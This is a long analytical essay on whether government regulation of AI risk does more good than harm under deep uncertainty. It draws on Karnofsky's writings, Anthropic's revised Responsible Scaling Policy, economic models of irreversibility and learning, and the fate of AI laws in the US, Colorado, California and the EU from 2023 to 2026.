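# Whether government action on AI risk does more good than harm under deep uncertainty

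## Karnofsky's case for caution and how experience changed it

Government action on AI risk includes the laws, agencies, research funding and treaties that aim to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. These harms range from help with biological weapons to a loss of human control over AI systems. Most of the proposed rules would apply to frontier developers, the companies training the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People who want governments to act early point out that nobody can undo a catastrophe, while those who prefer to wait answer that a law based on a wrong guess also does harm and may stay in force long after the guess has proved wrong.

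This is a choice under deep uncertainty, meaning that people do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. The textbook method of weighting each outcome by its probability helps little when nobody has probabilities that others accept. Two other ideas are more useful here. A low-regret action is one that helps in many possible futures and has little downside if the worry proves wrong. Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more.

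This section starts with Holden Karnofsky's worries about government involvement. In 2023 he was a leader of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, and he has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025. He is married to Anthropic's president, and in 2023 he disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

### The February 2023 post

In February 2023 Karnofsky published *How major governments can help with the most important century* on his blog, Cold Takes, just after writing a similar piece of advice for AI companies. He thought governments could play crucial roles in the future, but he was nervous about most of the ways they might get involved at the time. He was thinking mainly of the United States.

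Karnofsky started from the view that people still knew very little about what the key future situations would look like. For that reason, he had urged companies to take steps that had limited downsides and would be useful in many different futures. He worried more about governments because they are "stickier", meaning they have a much harder time than companies getting rid of rules and processes that no longer make sense. So he preferred that governments keep their options open and not commit to specific regulations or projects yet. The statutes of 2023 to 2026 have begun to test his claim that governments are stickier.

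The case for waiting depends on both points. Ignorance alone doesn't justify waiting, because a government that waits is also making a guess. But if a legislature can add a rule later and cannot easily drop one, a mistaken rule does more harm than a late one. The argument is weaker where delay is also hard to reverse, for example if a dangerous capability spreads before anyone can control it, and Karnofsky gave that possibility little space. He also did not discuss how American federalism complicates the argument. Congress can override state laws on the same subject (preemption), so one federal statute can shut down experiments in many states at once.

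His remaining reason concerned the direction of government action more than its timing. Karnofsky described two ways of looking at the arrival of powerful AI. In what he called the caution frame, a hurried race to powerful AI endangers everyone, so cooperation and delay are valuable. The danger might come from AI systems that form their own goals and defeat humanity, or from people who race to lock in their own values. People who think this way want more trust between the major powers and less money for AI research. In the competition frame, the main concern is which country or company gets powerful AI first, because the leader will make the important decisions. People who hold that view favor speed, investment at home and often a harder line abroad. Karnofsky found both frames partly persuasive, but he thought governments leaned far too heavily toward competition. Three years later, Anthropic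 described a policy environment that had moved toward competitiveness and growth, roughly as he had feared.

Karnofsky adds another reason in a footnote. Any attempt to get governments to do something useful about AI also raises AI's profile relative to other issues, and even a very influential person has trouble predicting what the government will then do. An insider at a company that already works on AI has a better chance of steering the result. If this is right, it is an argument against lobbying for good policies as well as bad ones, since advocates can't control what governments do with the attention they bring to AI.

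His recommendations were modest. He wanted governments to avoid premature actions, including more research on making AI more capable, and to hire and educate people who could weigh both frames. His top concrete suggestion was to gather intelligence on the state of AI in other countries. If a rival was close to deploying something dangerous, it would be essential to know, and if none was close, knowing that could prevent a paranoid race. He also wanted agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Together the two agencies spent over $10 billion a year. He recommended that governments keep options open for future monitoring and regulation, build relationships with leading AI researchers before a crisis, and strengthen information security, where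 he thought governments were often better than companies. He added that voters could help by not putting terrible people in power.

Karnofsky did not use the terms "deep uncertainty" or "low-regret" in the post, though the second describes most of this list well. He also did not discuss regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are shaped to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, rather than the public. Other people raise that concern, often as an accusation against Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that its advocacy of regulation draws this accusation.

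### If-then commitments

By late 2023, Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI above 10 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and in the same way as existing ones. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause AI development under a global regime backed by regulation. But he was unsure about campaigning for a pause, because he thought the likely result was a partial pause that left out some countries or methods. Progress might then resume faster than before, and in a more intense race.

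Two of his hypothetical cases show how far his worry had shifted from sticky rules to ones that disappear too easily. He thought a moratorium on the largest training runs would probably be good if Congress legislated it with broad public support, even if enforcement was weak at first. But he thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was spotty and the next president was likely to overturn it.

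His answer to both worries was the if-then commitment, a company's promise or a legal requirement that if an AI model has a specified dangerous capability, certain protections must be in place. He helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop the idea in 2023. In September 2024 he explained it at length in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

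The paper's example is a model that could coach someone through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Karnofsky set the tripwire at the point where the model would give a person with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent. Once a model reaches that point, its developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Both protections are necessary because users can often get around a model's refusals (a "jailbreak"), and anyone who holds the weights can remove them. A developer that cannot provide both protections should neither deploy the model nor keep it, and in practice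 should stop further development when the warning signs appear.

If-then commitments are a neat response to deep uncertainty because people who expect a dangerous capability next year can make the same commitment as people who never expect it. They require little of the skeptics beyond testing. They also seem to avoid premature regulation, since the burdensome requirements apply only once the danger appears. These advantages depend on someone being able to tell when the condition has been met.

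The paper acknowledges that this is hard. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can approximate it in a laboratory with harmless stand-ins, but that is slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were much easier, such as questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably not dangerous, but passing one doesn't show whether it is.

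Karnofsky sketched a path to regulation. For one or two years, more companies, and perhaps governments, would publish voluntary commitments and learn which ones worked. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow. Policymakers could then write proven practices into law, conceivably in as little as two years or so. In the meantime they could encourage companies to make commitments, but he thought it was likely too early to prescribe particular ones. He also said that voluntary promises would not hold against large commercial opportunities, and that regulation should eventually be stricter than whatever companies impose on themselves. To keep careful firms from losing ground to careless ones, early commitments could include an escape clause for when a rival without such limits was about to pull ahead.

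Laws arrived within about two years. Anthropic's (2026) announcement of its rewritten policy listed California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Codes of Practice as measures that start to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. These measures adopted mostly the duty to have a framework. Karnofsky judged in February 2026 that no legislature had come close to requiring specific ambitious protections, or a pause under stated conditions.

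### What Anthropic learned from running one

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published policy on catastrophic risk, was the first full trial of the idea. The September 2023 version set out the protections required at each level of AI capability, and the company promised to pause if they were not ready in time. Karnofsky began advising on the policy about a year later and then made it his main job. In February 2026 he led the effort to replace it with a third version, which drops the promise to pause, and explained at length why he had wanted the change.

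Some of the old policy had worked. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its "ASL-3" protections, which deal chiefly with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believed the company had become better at resisting jailbreaks in this area than it would have been without something close to the RSP. The work involved many teams with other priorities, and they cooperated because the goal was public and the leadership supported it. He was less sure that the effort was worth all the other work it displaced. On security, he suspected that the focus on protecting model weights had drawn attention away from duller improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

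The fixed thresholds were meant to discipline Anthropic's judgment, but the higher ones gave the people judging a reason to want a particular answer. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of them, its policy would have called for a unilateral pause or slowdown. That would have greatly harmed the company and, in Karnofsky's view, done little good for anyone else. He described enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that protections were on track. He had felt that pressure himself, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls.

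Some of the protections were also out of reach. The general understanding was that the higher levels would require Anthropic to keep its model weights safe from state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of reaching those capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to have such security by then without halting development, possibly for years. Anthropic cited a RAND report that rates the strongest level of security as not currently possible and likely to need help from the national security community. A target so far out of reach did not create urgency. Staff could try measures that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope the requirement never took effect.

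Karnofsky also described a "grey zone", which the 2024 paper had partly predicted. Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after much work that included a randomized controlled trial, he still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic gave the same account of its biology tests: the models pass most of the quick ones, the slow ones have given ambiguous results, and more powerful models are already out by the time a slow study ends. A cautious company may therefore have to stop long before it can persuade others to do the same. Karnofsky expected that a company pausing in that gap would look alarmist and that its rivals would benefit.

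The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals that are supposed to be ambitious but achievable. One goal, from February 2026, was to develop an in-house method by January 2027 that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026. This is mildly encouraging for the new approach, though Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it was met.

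In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research institute GovAI, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund pointed out that the company lowered none of its existing protections, but thought that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argued that Anthropic had broken promises people relied on and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other in the future.

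All of this is one insider's account of a single case. Karnofsky was defending a change he had led at a company in which his family has a large stake, and no other company ran the same policy in a way that would allow a comparison. Anthropic's official announcement agrees with him about the ambiguity and the unreachable protections, but that is not independent confirmation. The pressure to judge models safe is his own testimony, though it is more credible because it is awkward for an employee to volunteer.

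It is not obvious how much of this carries over to governments. The case against pausing in the grey zone applies mostly to a company that pauses alone. A law that binds every domestic competitor would remove much of that problem, though foreign competitors would remain. Governments could also supply some of the security help that a company lacks. Unless someone else judged the models, developers would still have an incentive to find them safe, and that incentive would probably grow if a fine or a ban depended on the finding. It would also still be difficult to set good thresholds years in advance.

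The episode also complicates the contrast Karnofsky drew in 2023 between governments, which are slow to change their policies, and companies, which can change theirs quickly. He first pushed for the new policy in February 2025, and the change took a year of hard work. If a voluntary document at a single firm is that hard to revise, his worry about statutes looks stronger. His critics can fairly answer that the document was meant to be somewhat hard to revise, because a promise to stop is worth having only if it is hard to drop just before it would start to bind.

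Karnofsky agreed that society cannot leave AI risk to the companies, and he was disappointed at how little interest there was in regulation strong enough to keep risks low. If political will surged, he would go well beyond keeping options open and propose something like drug approval, in which developers must make the case that risks are low but may choose how to make it.

Later in 2026 Anthropic did slow down on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He said the delay was for better security for the weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted it, in a passage copied to the forum LessWrong by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. In February Karnofsky had not believed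 that any frontier developer would slow by a significant amount on the basis of an RSP-like policy. Six weeks may or may not count as significant, but Amodei called it very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay does show that a company can slow down without a fixed threshold to force it.

### Whether 2023 was the time to slow AI

The new policy also reopened an old dispute about strategy. Karnofsky's main opponent on LessWrong was Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs the site. Habryka, as quoted by thezvi, thought the old policy was unworkable and did not want Anthropic to keep it. He believed the company should never have published it but should still answer for breaking its promise.

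Habryka objected to the years spent on conditional rules. Around 2023, he recalled, people worried about AI had to choose between telling policymakers that progress was already too fast and asking them for promises about what to do later. Most chose the promises. He guessed that about 60 percent of the field's talent and funding moved toward such plans, including the groups that build tests for dangerous capabilities. He thought they had achieved little, since no country had adopted real if-then commitments, the few companies that tried something similar regretted it, and nobody had worked out how to attach a capability test to a law. He argued that the effort should have gone into measures that slow AI at once, such as liability for harm, taxes on AI chips, limits on data centers, and plain talk with policymakers about the danger of extinction.

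Karnofsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. Political will for any kind of slowdown had fallen well short of his hopes, and he thought this counted even more heavily against those who had demanded an immediate pause. He added that, in hindsight, a global pause in 2023 would have been worse on its merits than one at around the point where the original RSP implied a pause. He thought the earlier pause would have prevented a great deal of useful alignment research on better models and avoided almost no catastrophic risk.

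Habryka replied that he was not defending a sudden pause in 2023, which had never seemed feasible to him. He wanted friction added gradually until it amounted to a pause. If asked in earlier years for the ideal moment to halt, he would probably have named roughly the level of capability he now expected in early 2027. He thought an early pause would have been worth having mainly because it would have made later ones more likely. This is his best point, because Karnofsky's comparison matters only if the later pause is still available. A pause in 2023 may well be worse than one in 2027, but the later one may not be possible if nobody has practiced restraint or built the means to carry it out.

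Karnofsky's best reply was that testing models for dangerous capabilities and then adding matching protections had changed what companies do. He saw significant elements of this approach in SB 53 and the European Code of Practice, while explicit attempts to slow AI had achieved nothing, as far as he could tell. Habryka thought European law supported his own side, because the EU's AI Act places duties on developers as soon as it takes effect, without waiting for a model to cross a threshold. He first suggested that the RSP drove most of Anthropic's safety work, but later cut his estimate to something like 15 or 20 percent.

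Karnofsky judged 2023 knowing how the next two years went. In late 2023 he had written that it was hard to rule out that a modest increase in scale might produce models with catastrophic risks. That did not happen, so in retrospect little seems to have been lost in exchange for the research time. A government deciding in 2023 could not have known this. Its choice would have depended on whether asking for restraint early makes people more willing to slow down later or, through false alarms, less willing. Karnofsky and Habryka still disagree about this, and no government has yet imposed the steady friction Habryka wanted for long enough to find out.

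## What formal models say about acting before a risk is understood

Economists worked on a version of Karnofsky's question long before anyone asked it about AI. A government facing a possible danger has reason to act early because the harm may be irreversible, but the rule it adopts may be irreversible too, which is a reason to wait. Karnofsky's argument about sticky governments concerns the permanence of rules.

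Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that people could develop now or later but never restore, while information about the consequences arrived over time. As Fisher and Hanemann (1985) explained in *Quasi-Option Value*, a planner who compares today's best estimates and ignores that better ones are coming will be too quick to develop. A hypothetical tax on development, equal to the "quasi-option value" (the model's form of option value), would correct the mistake. Arrow and Fisher concluded that irreversibility lowers the benefit of a step, but that the benefit may still exceed the cost.

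The same reasoning applies to a rule that nobody can repeal. In *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, Pindyck (1998) modeled two kinds of irreversibility together. A power company that installs scrubbers cannot get its money back, so an early policy has a sunk cost, but it also has a "sunk benefit" if it prevents lasting pollution. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both and can err in either direction. In one numerical example with a permanent policy, a slowly decaying pollutant and uncertain future damage, society should wait until the damage reaches $32 a ton, twice the level at which the ordinary method would recommend acting. Pindyck also cites Charles Kolstad, who found that when both the pollution and the cost of the policy are irreversible, uncertainty may justify either more or less action at the start.

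### A worked example

An invented example with two periods shows how much the power to repeal a rule matters. The rule costs 10 per period and fully prevents the harm. The danger is real with probability p, and if it is real, leaving the first period unregulated causes a loss of D, including any lasting damage. Everyone learns whether the danger is real before the second period, and if it is, the government keeps or adopts the rule.

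Suppose the government can repeal the rule, and the danger is real with probability p. If the government acts at once, it pays 10 in the first period and another 10 later only if the danger is real, so the expected cost is 10 + 10p. If it waits, it risks a harm of D and pays 10 for the rule later if the danger is real, so the expected cost is pD + 10p. Acting at once has the lower expected cost when pD exceeds 10.

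Suppose nobody can ever repeal the rule. Acting at once then costs 20 whether or not the danger is real, while waiting still costs pD + 10p, so acting at once is better only when pD exceeds 20 − 10p. The break-even harm rises from 50 to 90 if the chance of danger is 20 percent, and the break-even probability rises from 10 percent to about 18 percent if the harm is 100.

Most real rules lie between irrevocable and freely repealable. If an unneeded rule has a 50% chance of staying in force, the break-even harm at p = 0.2 is 70. The number of periods matters more. If the example runs for ten periods instead of two, and everyone still learns the truth after the first, the break-even harm is 410 for an irrevocable rule and 50 for one the government can repeal. Rules that are hard to repeal therefore require a larger harm to justify them, perhaps much larger, but a large enough harm still does.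 Karnofsky's argument needs an estimate of how long unneeded rules last and what they cost during that time.

In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) models a similar choice about pollution. The policy costs $2 billion, and by the ordinary method, adopting it today yields a net gain of $0.5 billion. The alternative is to wait ten years to learn whether the pollution is very damaging or only mildly so. If society can never recover the policy's cost, waiting is better by $0.087 billion. If it can recover 90 percent of the cost by reversing the policy, acting now is better by $0.098 billion. Acting now is also better if the policy is irrevocable but the pollutant decays half as fast. Fairly small changes in how irreversible the policy or the pollution is can change the answer.

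Pindyck also found that wider uncertainty favored waiting. When he spread the two possible levels of damage further apart and kept their average the same, the advantage of waiting grew from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. Only the mild outcome affects the value of waiting, because only then would society regret having paid for the policy. He called this a "good news principle." The result depends on the average staying fixed, so it doesn't imply that the less people know about AI, the longer they should wait. If people learn that the worst case is worse than they thought, and nothing else changes, the expected harm rises and the case for acting gets stronger.

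### Whether people learn by waiting or by using the technology

The worked example has so far assumed that the government learns the truth whatever it does. But a rule may itself prevent learning, for instance if it keeps a product off the market and only use would reveal the product's dangers. Suppose the government can repeal its rule freely, but the rule stops all learning, and a second unregulated period would cost D again if the danger is real. A government that acts first then enters the second period knowing no more than before. At p = 0.2, it will keep the rule for any harm above 50, at a total cost of 20. Waiting still reveals the truth and has an expected cost of pD + 10p. The break-even harm is therefore 90, the same as for a rule that cannot be repealed, because a government that acts first never learns anything that would give it a reason to repeal the rule.

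Fisher and Hanemann distinguished two kinds of learning. In independent learning, information arrives without development, as when biologists study a forest's plants without anyone cutting it down. In dependent learning, development itself produces the information, as when an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil. They thought independent learning was often the more relevant case, but said this was an empirical question. Economists writing about AI have since built models on each assumption and come to nearly opposite recommendations.

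*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which people learn about a new technology's risk by waiting. Each sector can switch from an old technology to the new one, which improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, the probability μ that one is coming falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ), where λ is the rate at which it would arrive. The fall in μ does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology, so a sector should switch when its immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck after a disaster. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and the others follow as μ falls.

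Acemoglu and Lensman illustrated this with a 20 percent initial chance of disaster, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They assumed that a disaster, if one were coming, would take 20 years on average to arrive, and that half of the sectors using the technology would then be unable to stop using it. Under these assumptions, 20 years without a disaster lower its probability from 20 percent to about 8 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent. A better technology should be adopted more slowly because, by assumption, the damage grows with its capabilities, and because a short delay matters less when the later gains are larger.

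Private firms would move faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax tailored to each sector could correct the problem, though regulators would need very detailed information to set it. They also suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Their model assumes that the government can change course at any moment, so it leaves out Karnofsky's worry that policies are hard to reverse. It also assumes that learning doesn't depend on adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that they chose this assumption mostly for simplicity, and that early adoption may help people learn.

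Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reversed that assumption with a two-period model in which harm is discovered only through use. If AI is harmful and a share x of the economy adopts it, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period is x. With a 20 percent chance of harm and half the economy using AI, finding no harm in the first period lowers the probability that AI is harmful to about 11 percent. With no adoption, it stays at 20 percent however long people wait.

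When adoption is reversible, the chance to learn from a trial favors moving faster. In an invented two-period example, AI brings a benefit of 1 each period but also causes damage of 4 each period if it is harmful, and the second period counts almost as much as the first. Without learning, society should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25 percent. With learning, it should try AI if the chance is below about 40 percent, because it can stop after one period if AI proves harmful and keep the benefit for a second period if it doesn't.

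Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, optimists should slow down and mild pessimists may want to speed up. With the same invented numbers, a planner who sees a 20 percent chance of harm should start by adopting AI in about two-thirds of the economy instead of all of it. At 27 percent, a planner who would otherwise adopt nothing should start with a little under half. Such a large irreversible experiment makes sense only because the damage is limited. Gans mostly has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his planner survives them and can use what was learned. Someone who fears a loss of human control cannot assume that the planner would still be able to do so.

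AI research offers some evidence for both ways of learning. Karnofsky, who claims that a pause in 2023 would have prevented useful alignment research, assumes that researchers needed better models to study. But a developer can train and test a model without releasing it, so this kind of learning doesn't require the wide adoption that Gans describes. Learning also takes time. Anthropic's slower biology studies ended after more powerful models were out, which suggests that faster scaling can leave people knowing less about each model. A formal model useful for policy has to include both ways of learning.

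### Limits that move with the evidence

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that the government learns as much as the firms do, but AI developers usually know more about their own systems than regulators do. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) models this gap. A firm decides how far to develop a technology, such as how much computing power to use in training, and learns privately as it goes. The regulator does not know what the firm will learn or how quickly, so it looks for the policy with the best worst-case result across every way the firm might learn.

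Koh and Sanguanmoo's answer is a fixed fee to take part, no additional tax as development proceeds, and then a hard quota. Leaving development below the quota untaxed keeps the firm responsive to bad news. Because the firm always wants more development than the regulator does, any news bad enough to make the firm stop would make the regulator want to stop too. The quota deals with what Koh and Sanguanmoo call "weak optimism", in which the firm is just confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would stop. This can easily happen when harms are rare and extreme, since each stage without a disaster makes the firm a little more confident. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, without a quota, worst-case losses can be unlimited, even under some taxes on development. If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the quota as its beliefs change.

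Koh and Sanguanmoo's later paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), models learning from both development and the passage of time. A firm can scale up a technology but never scale it back. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would go if it controlled the technology, using only what it knows at that point, and forbids the firm to go further. Below that cap, the firm pays nothing and may go as slowly as it likes. The regulator decides how much to raise the cap as information comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm learns privately and across a broad range of ways in which its interests may differ from society's.

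The policy is also provably the only "time-consistent" one with this guarantee, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. The regulator never reaches a point where another policy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. It therefore has no reason to abandon the policy, and doesn't need a law that commits it to following through.

Among these models, the speed-limit model is the strongest answer to Karnofsky, who wanted governments to keep their options open. Holding the technology back early preserves the option to stop it later. When the evidence is unclear, as in a "grey zone" like Anthropic's, an if-then commitment lets a developer proceed, while a speed limit keeps the developer at the current cap until the regulator is confident enough to raise it.

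But Koh and Sanguanmoo obtain this result by assuming away most of what Karnofsky feared. Their regulator shares society's preferences, adjusts the cap as soon as it learns something, and never loses an election to someone with different aims. Their proofs do not cover a cap that a legislature writes into law and then neglects. The model also has no rival states. If a foreign developer keeps scaling while the domestic one waits, the cap leaves less time to learn and the dangerous technology may arrive anyway.

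Koh and Sanguanmoo are cautious about using the model to set policy. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter asked for a pause of at least six months on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that the letter seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They thought it possible that no policy was warranted yet, and left open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

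The model also covers only part of deep uncertainty. It allows for complete ignorance about how the firm learns, but it assumes the firm and the regulator start with the same known probability that the technology is dangerous. For AI, that probability is one of the main things people disagree about. In their earlier paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey of forecasters in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates of extreme AI risk differed by a factor of about 100. In the two-period example, that gap matters far more than stickiness. If one person puts p at 0.1 percent and another at 10 percent, their break-even harms for a repealable rule are 10,000 and 100, and making the rule irrevocable roughly doubles each figure.

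Finding out early is more valuable when a rule is hard to repeal. At p = 0.2 and a harm of 90, learning the truth before the first period is worth 8 to a government whose rule can be repealed and 16 to one whose rule cannot. This supports Karnofsky's advice to spend first on intelligence and research, provided that they can produce an answer before the harm arrives.

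## Whether early rules prove hard to undo or serve the companies they regulate

The AI laws and orders of 2023 to 2026 offer some early evidence on how long mistaken rules last. If Karnofsky was right that governments are slow to drop rules, they should be keeping AI rules after the reasons for them have gone, rather than narrowing, postponing or repealing bad ones within a few years. Their reasons for changing a rule also matter. A new government that scraps its predecessor's rule after an election shows that the rule was reversible, but it might have scrapped a good rule just as quickly.

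### The argument about sticky statutes

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, argue that lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Once a statute is in force, companies reorganize around it, and people whose jobs depend on compliance want to keep it. Mistakes in a large market's rules can also spread to other markets. Their best example is a furniture flammability rule that California adopted in 1975 and did not replace until 2013. It effectively became a national standard and put flame retardants, some of them potentially toxic, in homes across the country.

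Dickinson and Frazier expect AI laws to become outdated faster. Several bills single out dangerous models by the amount of computing power used to train them. As computing gets cheaper, more models cross a fixed threshold, and a rule meant for a few extreme cases ends up covering ordinary ones. However, they picked their examples to make a point and did not count how often legislatures correct their errors, so the furniture rule shows only that a bad standard can last for decades.

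If legislators must act, Dickinson and Frazier want three safeguards. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A sunrise clause delays a law until the government is ready to enforce it, for instance until an agency has staff who can evaluate a model. A mandatory review checks whether the law reduced the harm. In the two-period example above, a sunset clause that worked perfectly would lower the break-even harm from 90 to 50, because an unneeded rule would lapse.

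Sunset clauses can also end useful laws, because a legislature too distracted to repeal bad rules may also neglect renewals. Congress gave an expiry date to a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Its long-term renewal stalled partly because some politicians objected to a federal cybersecurity agency, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

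Dickinson and Frazier doubt that politicians have the patience for this and would rather rely mainly on the courts. Judges already apply flexible standards such as reasonable care to new machines, and lawsuits bring out facts that no legislature could have predicted. This works well for defamation or a car crash but is much less reassuring for a catastrophe, because courts award damages after people have been hurt and no company can pay for harm that exceeds everything it owns. Dickinson and Frazier do allow for narrow, temporary statutes where a risk is new and systemic.

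A few months earlier, Frazier had opposed New York's RAISE Act, and another law professor, Salib (2025), answered him in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. Salib is himself skeptical of most AI regulation, but he thought the objections to RAISE and to SB 1047, a similar California bill, would apply to any law, because every law has some vague terms, an underfunded enforcer, and costs that weigh more on small firms. He thought these two bills handled such problems better than most. They covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on training, let those companies choose their own safety measures, capped the penalties, and barred private lawsuits.

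Salib argued mainly that rejecting a decent bill makes sense only if someone can describe a better one and has reason to think a legislature will pass it. He saw no sign of that in Washington in June 2025, and he expected that if such bills failed, worse laws or none would follow.

### What governments have already undone

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 on his first day back in office, as he had promised during the campaign. He did so for political reasons, including a wish to stay ahead of China, and not because of any discovery about AI risk. The order had required developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government, but mostly it told agencies to study and plan. It still had a lasting effect, because the Commerce Department kept its AI safety institute under a new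 name. By June 2026, Trump had signed his own order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, Roll Call reported.

Colorado passed a law in May 2024 on discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, loans and housing. The governor signed it with open misgivings and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes in the spring of 2025, and in a special session that August they only postponed the start to the end of June 2026. Lobbying and the expected cost of compliance drove the delay, rather than experience of the law's effects, since it had not yet applied to anyone.

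The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by up to 16 months. It did so partly because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply, and partly because European leaders had grown anxious about competitiveness. The proposal left in place the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025.

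The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Dickinson and Frazier expect fixed numbers like this to go out of date. European legislators anticipated the problem and allowed the Commission to change the threshold without a new statute, and companies to argue that their models should not count. The Commission's power to change the threshold makes the rule far less rigid than the furniture standard was, though officials still have to use it.

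California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether anyone used them in risky settings. A group of experts he asked for advice reported in June 2025, and that September he signed a narrower bill, SB 53. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It also requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions, similar to the review Dickinson and Frazier propose.

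Salib's prediction was half right about California. The veto of SB 1047 led to another law within a year, and legislators wrote it with better advice. But the new law lacks the duty of reasonable care, which was the strongest part of SB 1047. Whether the wait was worthwhile depends on whether that duty would have prevented more harm than it caused, which is unknown because it never took effect.

These cases count against a simple version of Karnofsky's worry. In Washington, Colorado and Brussels, officials revoked, postponed or proposed to postpone major AI rules within about 16 months, not much longer than Anthropic took to rewrite its own voluntary policy. Politics usually influenced these decisions more than evidence did, which fits his later worry about rules that vanish too easily. But the cases are a weak test of what Dickinson and Frazier describe, because an executive order is the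 easiest kind of rule to revoke, and Colorado and the Commission acted before companies had rebuilt their businesses around the rules. Colorado's failed attempt to amend its law also shows that legislators can find it easier to postpone a law than to fix it.

### When Congress overrides the states

A government can also lock in the absence of rules. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban most state regulation of AI for ten years without putting a federal safety law in its place. Salib opposed the ban because no state yet had a law on catastrophic AI risk, so there was no confusing patchwork of state laws to fix, and Congress could still override one if it appeared later. This is an option-value argument against early preemption, like Karnofsky's against early regulation. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

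The next attempt, a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, offered federal rules in exchange. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it in June 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. For three years, Congress would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws that regulate their use. According to a document from Trahan's office, federal law would absorb the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, among others, but state attorneys general could enforce the new standards.

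New knowledge helped the bill gain support. According to LawAI, a research institute that works on AI law, Obernolte had looked for months for a Democratic partner, and Trahan wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support the bill. LawAI wanted legislation as soon as possible to stop officials from relying on legal powers that were not designed for frontier AI and that gave the affected company no due process.

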